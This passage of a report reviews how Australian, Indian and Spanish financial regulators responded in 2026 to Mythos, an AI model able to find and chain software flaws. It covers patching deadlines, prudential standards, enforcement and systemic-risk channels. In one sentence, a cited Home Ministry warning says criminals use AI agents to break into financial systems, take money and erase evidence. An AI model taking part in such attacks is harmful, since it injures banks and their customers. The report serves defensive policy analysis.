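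APRA also found gaps in firms' security testing, both of the AI systems they were introducing and of their defences against attackers who use AI. The volume and speed of AI-assisted coding were straining the controls through which firms approve and release changes. Patches go through the same controls, which makes the demand for faster patching harder to meet. APRA wanted firms to patch faster and strengthen these controls, but did not discuss what to do when speed and caution conflict.

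Finally, staff were using AI tools outside the approved controls. APRA supported letting employees experiment, but many firms relied on written policies or checks after the event, with no technical barrier. If an employee pastes a customer's loan application into a public chatbot, the bank may find it in a log the next day, after the data has left.

The findings on patching and on testing defences are the most directly relevant to attackers with a tool like Mythos. The others are mainly about risks that firms create through their own use of AI.

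### Boards, suppliers and assurance

Boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many directors did not know enough about the technology to question management properly. APRA thought boards relied too much on presentations and summaries from AI vendors. *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026) describes a report by Australia's Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney that also found AI governance lagging in the industry.

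Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Their contracts often lacked specific terms on audits, incidents or model changes. Because suppliers increasingly build AI into other software, a firm may not know which company's model it depends on.

This concern became more concrete in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models. Days earlier, the company had extended access to some Australian organisations. McCarthy Hockey took no position on the order, but said that reliance on one foreign model was now a "sovereign access risk". A bank that used such a model to defend itself could lose access because of a decision made in another country, even without a technical fault or attack.

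APRA found that firms mostly tested their controls by checking samples at a single point in time, which suits conventional software better than a model whose behaviour can change. Few firms monitored their models continuously, and many internal auditors lacked the skills and tools to examine the models.

### What APRA expects of firms

The letter contains separate lists for boards and executives. The main expectations are that firms will:

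- make sure directors understand AI well enough to set its direction and challenge management
- patch on time, secure their system settings and tightly control accounts with special powers
- search for vulnerabilities automatically, run penetration tests and restrict what AI agents can do
- test code written by AI, and the software components they take from others
- keep a list of their AI tools and uses, with clear responsibility for each from design to retirement
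- have a workable fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation
- know their AI suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers, and plan for the loss of a critical one
- monitor AI systems continuously, with risk and audit staff who can assess them independently

APRA gave no figures for any of this. Unlike FS-ISAC, it set no deadline for patching and asked only that it be "timely". In June McCarthy Hockey said that patching would have to work at "machine speed", but she gave no figure either. She also said that small flaws once a low priority for patching now mattered more, because Mythos could link them into a major breach. She cited AISI's test on undefended networks as evidence.

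### The rules behind the letter

APRA issued no new rule and relied on prudential standards that already bind the firms. McCarthy Hockey said in the press release that APRA was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", and in the letter APRA left open further policy action. The letter cites none of the standards by number, but the release mentions information security, operational risk management, governance and data risk. In June, McCarthy Hockey named two standards, CPS 234 and CPS 230.

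APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) is the most important standard for this subject. It makes the board ultimately responsible for a firm's information security. A firm must keep its security capability in proportion to the threats it faces and adjust it as vulnerabilities and threats change. It must put controls in place "in a timely manner", test them systematically, and review and test its incident response plans every year. It must also assess the security of any supplier that manages some of its data or systems.

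APRA set no deadline for patches in this standard, which explains how it could ask for so much without a new rule. A bank that patches every serious flaw within 30 days could be timely one year and too slow the next because attackers have become faster, even if neither its behaviour nor the standard's wording has changed. The frequency of testing must likewise match the rate at which vulnerabilities and threats change.

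A flexible rule like this doesn't go out of date, but it leaves banks unsure whether they comply. APRA could have reduced the uncertainty by giving an example, such as an acceptable patching time for a critical flaw in an internet-facing system. But banks might have treated any such number as a target, even after attackers had become faster still.

CPS 234 also requires firms to notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of a security incident that had, or could have had, a material effect on the firm or its customers. Firms have 10 business days to report a material weakness in their controls that they do not expect to fix in time. A bank that concludes its patching process can't keep up with AI-assisted attackers may therefore have to tell APRA. Attackers need less than two weeks in the fastest cases, so the weakness notices are mainly useful for showing APRA where firms are vulnerable.

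CPS 230, the standard on operational risk, has been in force since mid-2025. A firm must identify its critical operations, such as payments, decide how much disruption to them it can tolerate, and plan to stay within that limit. It must also manage the risks from its most important suppliers, so the letter's demands about fallbacks and AI providers mostly fall under this standard. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) prints the enforceable paragraphs in blue boxes and treats everything outside them as guidance. The April letter is also guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break a rule, but a firm that does so may be breaching the standards the letter is based on.

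The third standard, CPS 220, covers risk management as a whole. It requires banks and insurers to have a framework for managing all their material risks and a board-approved statement of how much risk they will accept. The letter's passages on risk appetite and board oversight deal with the same subjects, though McCarthy Hockey did not name the standard in June.

APRA ended its main argument by warning that it would take stronger supervisory action and, "where appropriate, pursue enforcement" if a firm failed to manage AI risks in a way that suited its size and complexity.

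### The securities regulator's letter of 8 May

Eight days later the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sent its own letter, signed by Commissioner Simone Constant. ASIC licenses financial services firms and supervises their conduct and the securities markets, so its letter also reached stockbrokers, fund managers and advisers that APRA does not supervise.

The letter from ASIC (2026) is shorter than APRA's and deals only with cyber security. It does not name Mythos, though the accompanying press release does. Constant's main message was that firms should not "wait for perfect clarity" about the new models before improving their basic defences. She wrote that these expectations were not new, but attackers would now test existing controls more often and under greater pressure.

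ASIC was more specific than APRA about patching. It told firms to patch promptly and to review their patching process, including the difficulties that daily patching could cause for identifying, testing and approving critical updates. It wanted firms to consider the combined effect of related weaknesses, since an attacker can now more easily join small flaws into an exploit chain. It also told them to assume that an intruder will get in and to restrict movement between systems, the containment approach discussed above.

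Constant also wanted boards to ask for evidence, such as test results, audit findings and lessons from incidents, rather than rely on management's assurances alone. This position drew on a recent court case in which ASIC won an A$2.5 million penalty against FIIG Securities, an investment firm, for cyber security failures. ASIC concluded from the judgment that a firm's management of cyber risk must be demonstrably effective and proportionate to its business.

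In the letter sent to firms, Constant asked them to "please ensure" that their boards and risk committees discussed it. ASIC's press release, however, said firms were "required" to put the letter before those bodies.

The law firm Ashurst called APRA's letter a "genuine turning point" because it signalled that AI in finance had moved well beyond experiments while controls had not kept up. Nayyar (2026), in *Cyber and AI*, thought ASIC's letter was notable for its traditional advice, and described it as going "back to the future".

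The traditional advice is easy to defend because separate networks, limited permissions and tested backups help against an intruder whether or not AI found the way in. But a bank that already has good basic security learns little from either letter about how much faster it now needs to act.

### The roundtables and the questions for boards

APRA and ASIC then held nine joint meetings with the industry in June and July. More than 600 people from over 380 organisations attended, including banks, insurers, payment companies, mortgage brokers and important suppliers that neither regulator supervises. ASD supported the meetings, and the central bank, the Treasury and the competition authority also took part.

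One purpose was to spread knowledge from large firms to small ones. McCarthy Hockey expected the largest institutions to get early access to the most advanced models, and wanted them to share what they learned with competitors and suppliers. Some large institutions had already offered technical help to smaller companies, and workshops followed the meetings. Competition law can restrict such cooperation, so the regulators advised firms to apply to the competition authority for an exemption if they wanted to exchange commercially sensitive information.

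APRA and ASIC summarised the discussions on 27 August in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). Many participants said that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had made the risk clear to them, and that their boards had become more interested. They stressed that directors should take the hardest decisions before an attack, such as who may shut down a service and which systems to restore first. CrowdStrike's data support this view, since intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second system, which leaves hardly any time to consult a board.

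Participants at the roundtables were more cautious about using AI for defence than McCarthy Hockey had been in June. She had urged firms to "fight fire with fire", saying that nothing would find and patch vulnerabilities faster than AI. She had also cited a World Economic Forum paper in which 77% of organisations already used AI in cyber security and almost nine in ten of them reported greater efficiency. Participants were interested but thought that few such tools were yet well governed, measurable and usable on a large scale. Both views can be right, because a tool may save analysts time and still be too unreliable to change a bank's core systems unsupervised.

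The paper ends with a set of questions that participants thought boards should ask. In the press release of the same day, APRA (2026) called it a preparedness checklist. Its main points are these:

| Area | What the board should ask | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Have we settled who can shut systems down, and tested this under pressure? | Clear authority and crisis exercises |
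| Basic security | Can we fix critical vulnerabilities quickly enough and recover from a faster attack? | Tested backups, strong access controls and acceptable repair times |
| Suppliers | Which providers support our critical operations, and what happens if a shared one fails? | Maps of dependencies and tested fallbacks |
| Cooperation | Are we helping the industry deal with shared risks? | Joint exercises and exchange of information |

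APRA and ASIC added a useful test. A firm should treat it as a priority gap if its directors would debate a key decision for the first time during an incident. But the checklist again leaves each firm to decide what repair times are acceptable. The paper as a whole reports what people said at meetings, so it is better evidence of firms' awareness than of their readiness. The regulators seem to have agreed, since their main conclusion was that firms had to move from awareness to action.

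In the press release, Constant made a stronger claim than the April or May letter had. She said, without giving an example, that attackers were already using frontier AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities that might previously have taken a team of professionals months to find.

The regulators also met executives from nine superannuation funds on 24 and 30 June. According to notes APRA (2026) published in September, boards' ability to oversee these risks varied between funds, and good training for directors was hard to provide. The executives thought CPS 230 had made funds focus more on their suppliers. They still struggled to see far down long supply chains or get reliable assurance about them, and considered the industry's dependence on a few providers a systemic risk.

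### Enforcement and supervision to December 2026

By early December there was no sign of an enforcement case based on the April letter. APRA won a major cyber security case and linked it to AI in its public comments, but the case concerned conduct from years earlier.

The case concerned Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, Australia's sixth largest. APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026) describes how a hacker got into about 257 customer accounts over five days in March 2023 and made 286 unauthorised transactions worth about A$490,000. The accounts belonged to Alliance Bank, a network of five mutuals that operated under Bendigo's licence. The bank had allowed very weak passwords, several accounts had the same password, and the login system let an attacker work out which customer numbers were valid. Penetration testers had found several of these weaknesses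 in 2020, but the bank had not fixed them.

On 10 August 2026, APRA began proceedings against Bendigo and Adelaide Bank under the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), which made banks and their senior managers accountable for how they ran the business. It was the first civil penalty case under the regime, according to *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, 2026). Bendigo admitted, among other things, that it had not systematically tested its login controls, as CPS 234 requires. In November the Federal Court approved a penalty of A$8 million, about sixteen times the amount stolen, according to *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach* (Martin, 2026). McCarthy Hockey, by then APRA's deputy chair, called the orders a reminder at a time when advances in AI were increasing the risk of cyberattacks.

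Nothing in the case suggests that the hacker used AI, and the bank had fixed the problems long before Mythos existed. The case is relevant mainly because it shows how APRA could enforce the expectations in its letter. APRA would have to prove a breach of a binding standard or law, as it did here with the help of CPS 234. A case about a bank's recent conduct would use the accountability regime that replaced BEAR for banks in March 2024. Proceedings began almost three and a half years after the attack on Alliance Bank, so the lack of a case by December 2026 is weak evidence of how seriously APRA meant its threat.

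Supervisory action can be quicker. On 18 August 2026 APRA imposed conditions on Bendigo's licence because of longstanding weaknesses in its management of non-financial risks. The bank must carry out a full programme of repairs, with an independent firm checking the work, and keep holding an extra A$50 million in capital until APRA is satisfied. These measures were not specifically about AI, but they show what "stronger supervisory action" can mean for a bank.

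APRA kept AI high on its agenda for the rest of the year. Cueto's *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (2026) describes its August corporate plan, which covers AI governance and reviews under CPS 230. In the plan, APRA also promises to keep the overall burden of regulation broadly flat by cutting duplicate reporting. The central bank supported the warning about attackers in its October stability review. Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026) reports the bank's view that AI was reducing the money and skill needed for sophisticated attacks on financial institutions.

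In November APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had worsened (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). APRA now plans to include disruption caused by AI in a stress test for the first time, in 2027. A stress test checks whether firms could withstand a severe but plausible crisis. Foreign suppliers are an obvious subject for one because 80 of the top 100 service providers are based outside Australia (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*).

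## India's Financial Services Secretary warns banks, 7 May 2026

M. Nagaraju, the Secretary of India's Department of Financial Services, raised Mythos in a speech to bankers in Mumbai on 7 May 2026, a week after APRA's letter. He was speaking at the first risk management summit of the Indian Banks' Association (IBA). PSU Watch's *Banks must prepare for cyber threats posed by AI models like Mythos*, a news agency report, quotes him as hoping that banks were well prepared "in case Mythos is released publicly in the country".

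Nagaraju said the model had alarmed regulators because of weaknesses in banks' old technology. He warned that one successful attack could "cascade quickly across institutions and markets". *Here’s what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks’ preparedness* (Kelkar, 2026) adds that he was referring to banks' links with payment systems, capital markets and fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services).

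He asked banks to test their resilience continuously, get better at responding to incidents and invest in cyber security. He also wanted their business continuity plans, which set out how to keep essential services going when systems fail, to be practical, up to date and regularly rehearsed. Press reports of the speech don't mention a deadline or patching.

Mythos was a small part of the speech. Lokmat Times' *DFS Secy Nagaraju urges banks to fortify "risk management" amid global volatility* (2026), which relies on the Finance Ministry's account, doesn't mention the model. In that account, Nagaraju spoke mostly about risk culture, tariffs and loan growth, called for chief risk officers with enough independence and resources, and urged banks to protect vulnerable customers. The state broadcaster's News On AIR ran a cheerful headline, *Indian economy growing well, banking sector stable* (2026).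 The public therefore knows of the Mythos warning from reporters rather than the ministry, whereas APRA put its own warning in writing.

### Old systems with new connections

Nagaraju thought banks were highly vulnerable because they depend on old systems, are closely connected to one another and operate in real time. These weaknesses make each other worse.

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on a program written in the 1990s for clerks in its branches. The programmers assumed every instruction would come from a trusted terminal, so the program checks very little. The bank has since connected it to a phone app, an instant payment network and several fintech lenders. A stranger who gets through one of these connections may now be able to exploit a flaw that once only a clerk could reach, and could use instant transfers to take the money out before anyone notices. Because customers expect to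 pay at any hour, the bank has few quiet periods in which to shut the program down and patch it.

A program can be unsafe even after decades of use, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows. Software that a bank wrote itself may be in less danger than Anthropic's results suggest, because the model had the source code in those searches and an outside attacker usually would not. But old programs run on operating systems and databases that many other companies use, and attackers can study those for as long as they like.

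Indian institutions also rely heavily on other companies for security work, so an incident at one supplier could spread to many of them. Outlook Money's *AI-Enabled Cyber Threats Seen As Biggest Risk In The Next 12 Months* describes a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) survey in which banks and other lenders rated AI-enabled attacks as their biggest cyber risk for the coming year. However, the survey measures lenders' concerns, and the reports of Nagaraju's speech include no figures on the age of Indian banks' systems, so his point is best read as a general one about the industry.

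### What a public release would change

If Anthropic released Mythos publicly, anyone who could open an account and pay could use it, including small cooperative banks, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and fraudsters. The model's own safeguards would then be the main barrier to misuse, and Anthropic considered them too weak at the time.

Nagaraju spoke of a release "in the country", but a release anywhere would have put Indian banks at risk. Someone in another country can attack a bank in Mumbai over the internet, and an exploit for a widely used program works wherever that program runs. A developer can refuse accounts from a particular country, but users can disguise their location or buy access from a reseller. The developer loses even that control if it lets people download the model and run it on their own computers. Holding back a release in India alone could therefore leave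 Indian banks without a tool that their attackers had. Comparable models reached the public later in the year.

India had first responded by barring its banks from using Mythos, a precaution in place on 1 May while it negotiated with the United States for access, according to Regulation Asia's *Reserve Bank of India* news page. Such a ban can make sense because a bank that uses a foreign company's model on its own systems may reveal how they are built or send customer data abroad, and India has rules on keeping certain data in the country. But the ban does nothing to stop an attacker, and few banks could have used Mythos anyway, since Anthropic decided who got it.

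### How much weight the Secretary's words carry

Nagaraju could not write supervisory rules or penalise a bank for ignoring his speech, but he had influence over state-owned banks. The Department of Financial Services' *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists appointments to the boards of these banks and of the RBI among the department's tasks. The Secretary also sat on the RBI's central board, according to the RBI's *Monetary and Credit Information Review* (2026).

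The head of a state-owned bank therefore had good reason to take the speech seriously. For a private bank, it was mainly a sign of the government's concerns. Neither could learn from it what counted as good preparation, so banks had to look to the Finance Minister, the regulators and India's computer emergency team for that.

### The Finance Ministry's meeting with banks, 23 April

The government had been working on the issue for at least two weeks before the speech. Asia Insurance Post's *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026), published on 22 April, cites people familiar with the central bank's thinking as saying that the RBI's preliminary view was that Mythos could speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

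The next day Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the commercial banks. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) reports that Sitharaman called the threat from the latest AI model unprecedented. She directed banks to hire the best cyber security professionals and specialised agencies available, and to report suspicious activity immediately to the authorities, including the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cyber security agency. *Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026) adds that banks had to act in advance to prevent any attack from affecting customers or their deposits.

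Sitharaman also advised the IBA to develop a coordinated way for banks to respond to such threats, and wanted banks and CERT-In to share information about attacks in real time. Her proposals were more concrete than Nagaraju's speech to the IBA two weeks later. Reports of that speech don't describe the IBA's progress on the coordinated response. On the day of the April meeting, Nagaraju had sounded more relaxed, telling another audience that AI was both a threat and an opportunity for fintechs, according to TaxTMI.

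### The securities regulator's circular, 5 May

Two days before Nagaraju's speech, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's securities markets, issued a circular with Mythos in the title, the *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026). It went to stock exchanges, brokers and fund managers, and to banks that handle share issues or act as custodians. It did not cover banks' other business, such as deposits and loans.

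SEBI wanted firms to install the latest patches immediately. Where no patch existed, they could consider virtual patching, which leaves the faulty program unchanged and puts a filter in front of it to block attacks on the flaw. Firms also had to scan for vulnerabilities, with AI tools where possible, and press their suppliers for timely patches. Security staff had to examine even low-priority alerts, which is sensible because attackers can combine minor flaws.

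Under the circular, firms were also to keep a list of all their application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Firms were to accept connections only from approved parties and limit how many requests each party could make.

SEBI also required full documentation, impact analysis, structured review and rigorous testing for every change to a system, however minor. This includes patches, which firms also have to install immediately. SEBI didn't say in the circular which requirement takes priority when there isn't time for both, and APRA had left the same question open. Virtual patching helps a little, because a filter is usually quicker to test than a new version of the program.

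SEBI called the document an advisory but issued it under its statutory powers and told firms to read it with its existing cyber security framework, so it carried more legal weight than a speech. SEBI also set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to agree on common defences and share threat information. The task force's website, SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha*, has since published regular lists of vulnerabilities, accounts of incidents and lessons from crisis exercises. SEBI was already publishing lessons from such exercises in 2023.

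### CERT-In's deadlines for patching

CERT-In published a high-severity advisory on 26 April. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), the advisory warned that the newest AI models could find flaws, write exploits and carry out multi-stage attacks with very little human help.

A month later, on 25 May, it issued a 38-page guide for organisations of all kinds, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The guide contains what neither Nagaraju nor APRA had given banks, a set of deadlines:

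| Type of vulnerability | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Already exploited by attackers, in internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical and reachable from outside | 1 day |
| Already exploited by attackers, in internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented protections are in place |
| Critical, in valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

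If attackers need 5 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, a bank that meets all of these deadlines is exposed only to zero-days, while a bank that takes Moody's median time to patch is exposed for 64 days.

An organisation can meet the deadlines without installing a patch. It may instead reduce the risk in another way or, if the flaw is reachable from outside, take the system off the internet. This makes the 12-hour deadline less unrealistic than the comparison suggests, but a bank can hardly disconnect its payment system every time someone finds a serious flaw in it.

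CERT-In described the deadlines as "indicative" and encouraged organisations to adapt the guide to their own risks. It also proposed a 60-day timetable. In the first week, organisations would patch critical flaws and require a second proof of identity for access to important systems. They would improve monitoring and list their AI systems by day 30, and test their defences with simulated attacks by day 60. A large bank with old core systems would struggle to meet this timetable.

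Advice from CERT-In can still have legal consequences. In a May commentary on the April advisory, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) wrote that CERT-In had, in past enforcement, required organisations to show that they followed its relevant advisories. The firm concluded that the distinction between guidance and obligation was narrowing. CERT-In's formal directions require organisations to report cyber incidents to it within six hours, while APRA allows 72 hours for material incidents.

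### The review of state-owned banks, 29 May

Three weeks after his speech, Nagaraju chaired a review of the state-owned banks in New Delhi. News On AIR's *DFS Secretary reviews performance of Public Sector Banks in New Delhi* (2026) lists cyber resilience among the subjects, alongside profits, bad loans, small-business credit and government schemes. Participants also discussed stronger cyber security frameworks.

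The Finance Ministry said the banks had performed strongly in the financial year 2025–26, which ended on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. Their performance is therefore little evidence of how ready they were for it. The broadcaster's summary includes no findings on any bank's security. According to the summary, the banks were also to adopt "austerity measures at all levels", which is in tension with Nagaraju's earlier request that they invest in cyber security. A bank can do both by cutting other spending, but replacing a core system is expensive and easy to postpone.

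Nagaraju has since left the post. The RBI's review of May 2026 calls him "then Secretary", so he seems to have left around the end of that month.

### The Reserve Bank's instructions, June and July

The RBI supervises banks, so its instructions matter most to them. On 5 June, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J said the RBI had issued advisories and was fully prepared for both conventional and AI-related threats, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. He added that the authorities had watched Mythos closely in forums where financial regulators meet. The RBI's published summary of one such meeting, on 14 May, mentions geopolitical tensions but not AI.

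KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards (AI-ACT&RS)* (2026) summarises the main advisory, which came from the RBI's supervision department. Banks were to assume that attackers already use AI, and to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems, payments, APIs and stores of sensitive data before anyone exploited them. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) explains that one clause covers defence against such attackers and another covers the banks' own use of AI. The second covers much the same topics as APRA's letter, including AI agents, outside suppliers and audits.

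Outlook Business reports that the RBI also gave banks until the end of June to assess the gaps in their preparedness for AI, get their boards to approve the assessment and submit a plan with deadlines for closing the gaps. APRA had not asked for an assessment or a plan by a fixed date. Each Indian bank still chose its own deadlines, but supervisors could later check its progress against its plan.

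On 31 July, RBI issued binding *Cybersecurity, Technology* (2026) directions for commercial banks, effective the same day, with separate versions for other types of lender. According to *Cybersecurity, Technology Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework, July 31, 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, the directions require board-approved policies and clear duties for the chief information security officer. They also cover vulnerability management, incident response, recovery and suppliers.

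The directions were probably not a response to Mythos. They mostly combine and update existing requirements, and the RBI's *Master Directions* list includes new compliance directions from the same day, which suggests a general reorganisation of its rulebook. They are still relevant because the RBI can enforce them. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, welcomed them as timely and necessary and published a brief for banks (DSCI, 2026).

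### Checks on banks to December 2026

VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters report of 30 October, cites three unnamed people who said the RBI was asking banks for proof that they complied with existing rules and for details of how they were preparing for AI-related risks. One of them, a consultant to large banks, said banks were slow to put the RBI's directives into practice. Consultants earn money from such delays, but the RBI's request for proof suggests that it was not satisfied with the banks' assurances.

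The RBI also told banks to look for weaknesses in the APIs that connect them with fintechs and other lenders. On 9 October CERT-In had warned that hackers, possibly using AI-assisted tools, were stealing the credentials that banks use for these connections and moving money out. Faster patching does little to stop this, since a payment instruction with valid credentials looks genuine. SEBI's measures from May, such as accepting only approved connections, are more useful against such theft, but SEBI had addressed them to the securities industry.

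In November, the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre also warned banks and fintechs that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial systems, take money and erase the evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). A CERT-In advisory of 5 November, listed on SEBI's task force website, concerns growing AI-driven attacks on financial firms by a group CERT-In calls "Crafty Falcon".

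Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026), published on 23 November, describes financial institutions hiring chief information security officers in response to closer scrutiny from the RBI. Sitharaman had told banks in April to engage the best security professionals available, but by November there were not enough of them to meet demand.

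## The Bank of Spain's financial stability report, 14 May 2026

A week after Nagaraju's speech, the Bank of Spain published its spring financial stability report, a twice-yearly review of threats to the country's financial system. The chapter on risks covered Mythos in a five-page box, Box 5.3. APRA and the Indian authorities had mostly told banks how to protect themselves. The Bank of Spain also examined whether attacks on banks could grow into a system-wide financial crisis, and concluded that they could, but only under demanding conditions.

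The central bank had bigger worries than cyber risk. The same chapter, Banco de España's *Risk Analysis* (2026), opens with the war in the Middle East and puts cyber risk under "emerging risks", together with crypto-assets and climate change. The central bank expected cyber incidents to affect mainly banks' reputation and liquidity, meaning the money they have at hand to make payments on time.

The box is analysis and imposes no obligations. Daniel Pérez Cid, the central bank's director of financial stability, said it was also discussing the risks directly with Spanish banks, according to Devdiscourse's *AI: A Double-Edged Sword in Cybersecurity*.

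### From faster attacks to simultaneous ones

The Bank of Spain considered Mythos new because it finds flaws automatically and then combines them into exploit chains, which drastically shortens the time between discovery and misuse.

Speed is a problem for the whole financial system, not just for individual banks, because banks use the same products and rely on a few software and hardware suppliers. Anthropic had reported flaws in operating systems, browsers and libraries (ready-made code that programmers build into many programs). The Bank of Spain wrote that, in a bad case, attackers could use a flaw in a library to read private communications or forge the digital certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker with an exploit for such a component could hit many banks in the same week, in what the central bank called more "synchronised" waves of attacks.

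Sharing software makes simultaneous attacks on banks much more likely. If ten banks each have a 1% chance of a severe attack in any given week, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least five banks suffer one in the same week is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten run the same program, and attackers exploit a flaw in it against all of them in 1% of weeks, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of attacks is the same in both cases. Real banks are somewhere in between, since they share some software and configure it differently.

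The Bank of Spain wrote that even if Mythos turned out to be no better than its rivals, it would be another step in a steady improvement of the tools available to attackers, and that several such tools were likely to appear. The bank's argument therefore did not depend on Mythos being exceptional, which was a sensible way to avoid the dispute about Anthropic's marketing.

To cause a crisis, however, attackers would have to carry out "simultaneous, severe and prolonged" attacks on several banks, or on a supplier that much of the industry uses, and so destroy confidence in a large enough part of the system. An isolated incident is unlikely to do this. If only one bank is offline, its customers can use another, and if the outage ends by the next morning, few people will move their savings.

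In the box, the Bank of Spain explains well how AI could make attacks simultaneous, but less well why they would last long. The length of an outage depends largely on backups and on how well a bank has practised its recovery, and a faster attacker does not change either much. Outages might last longer if many banks were attacked at once, because they would all need the same specialists and suppliers, but the Bank of Spain does not discuss this.

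### Payments that do not arrive

Payments are the most direct route from a cyberattack to instability, and the Bank of Spain cited a real case. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) examines an attack in the United States that forced a technology supplier to banks offline for several days. Banks that used its services had trouble sending payments.

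An earlier version of the study, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), describes how Kotidis and Schreft used confidential daily data to follow the damage in rounds. In the first round, the supplier's customers could not send all their payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, even though the Fed gave them extra time. In the second, banks that had no connection with the attack received less money than they expected. A third round would have followed if those banks had been unable to pay others.

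The third round did not happen. Banks with enough reserves, the money they hold at the central bank, drew on them. Kotidis and Schreft found that, of the rest, the smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve and the larger ones from other banks. Their main numerical finding is that the continuity plans of the banks and the supplier cut the first-round effect by more than half. Large banks coped better than small ones, and being able to send payments after business hours helped stop the problem from spreading.

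In a hypothetical example, Bank B has €40 million in reserves, expects €100 million from Bank A today and owes €120 million to Bank C, so it would normally end the day with €20 million. If A's payment supplier is offline and nothing arrives, B is €80 million short, although nobody has attacked it. If A sends €60 million through a backup procedure, B is only €20 million short, which it can probably borrow. B can repay the loan if A sends the other €40 million in the evening.

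Most of this also applies to attacks that use AI. Bank B needs the money whether a person or an AI model found the flaw, so the study is good evidence of how an attack on one supplier can affect banks that don't use that supplier. The study is also encouraging because ordinary precautions contained the damage.

Those precautions might work less well against the attacks that worried the Bank of Spain. An attack through a flaw in a widely used operating system could disable a bank's backup along with its main system. Banks that are short of money can borrow from one another only while enough of them can still send payments. In the study, the supplier just went offline. If attackers had secretly changed payment records instead, banks might have had to stop and check what they owed, which a loan would not have solved. The "more than half" figure also comes from a single event, so other banks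 cannot count on the same rate.

According to Fox News, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled how far damage from an attack could spread through the US network for large payments between banks. They estimated that impairing any one of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the network on average. The estimate assumes a successful attack and does not cover how likely one is.

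The European Central Bank has since described much the same danger. In the foreword to its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), it named rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of outside suppliers as sources of operational risk. Fernandez (2026), in *El BCE advierte que la IA puede convertir un ciberataque en una crisis*, reports the ECB's warning that AI could worsen a cyberattack and set off a financial crisis if the attack hit a supplier that several banks share.

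### Customers who move their deposits

The second channel is confidence. The Bank of Spain wrote that there was already some evidence that cyberattacks make people move money, suddenly or gradually, to banks that seem safer, even if they are not. It cited *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets* (2026), by Fabian Gogolin, Ivan Lim and Francesco Vallascas.

Their study looks at small US banks that suffered successful attacks between 2005 and 2017, according to Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks*. In their working paper, Gogolin and colleagues explain that they compared hacked banks with others of similar size, using a method called difference-in-differences. Say deposits at the hacked banks' branches grew by 5% a year before the attack and 3% after it, while growth at the similar banks fell from 5% to 4%.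 The method puts one percentage point of the fall down to the attack and the other to whatever affected all the banks. (These percentages are invented.)

Deposit growth fell at small hacked banks but not at large hacked banks. Large banks in the same area gained market share, small borrowers found it harder to get credit, and small local businesses grew more slowly. The working paper attributes the shift to damaged reputations. It also finds that hacked banks attracted riskier mortgage applicants and had to lower their lending standards.

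The Bank of Spain summarised the study as linking cyberattacks to "deposit outflows", which slightly overstates the result, because deposits can grow more slowly without falling. If annual deposit growth at a branch with €50 million in deposits drops from 5% to 2%, the branch still gains €1 million that year, though its customers may be taking their new savings elsewhere.

*Ruffle Feathers* (2026), a more recent paper presented at a conference in July, supports the stronger wording. It covers US bank branches from 2010 to 2023 and compares attacked banks with similar banks that weren't attacked. It reports significant outflows at the attacked banks' branches and inflows at competitors in the same county.

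In both papers, the money customers withdrew went to other banks nearby, so it did not drain out of the financial system. This fits the Bank of Spain's view that isolated attacks are not systemic. It also makes the results hard to apply to a large AI-enabled attack, because the customers in these studies had, or thought they had, somewhere safer to go. If several large banks were offline at the same time, customers might want cash or foreign accounts, or might do nothing because they could not log in, and their response cannot be predicted from data on separate attacks.

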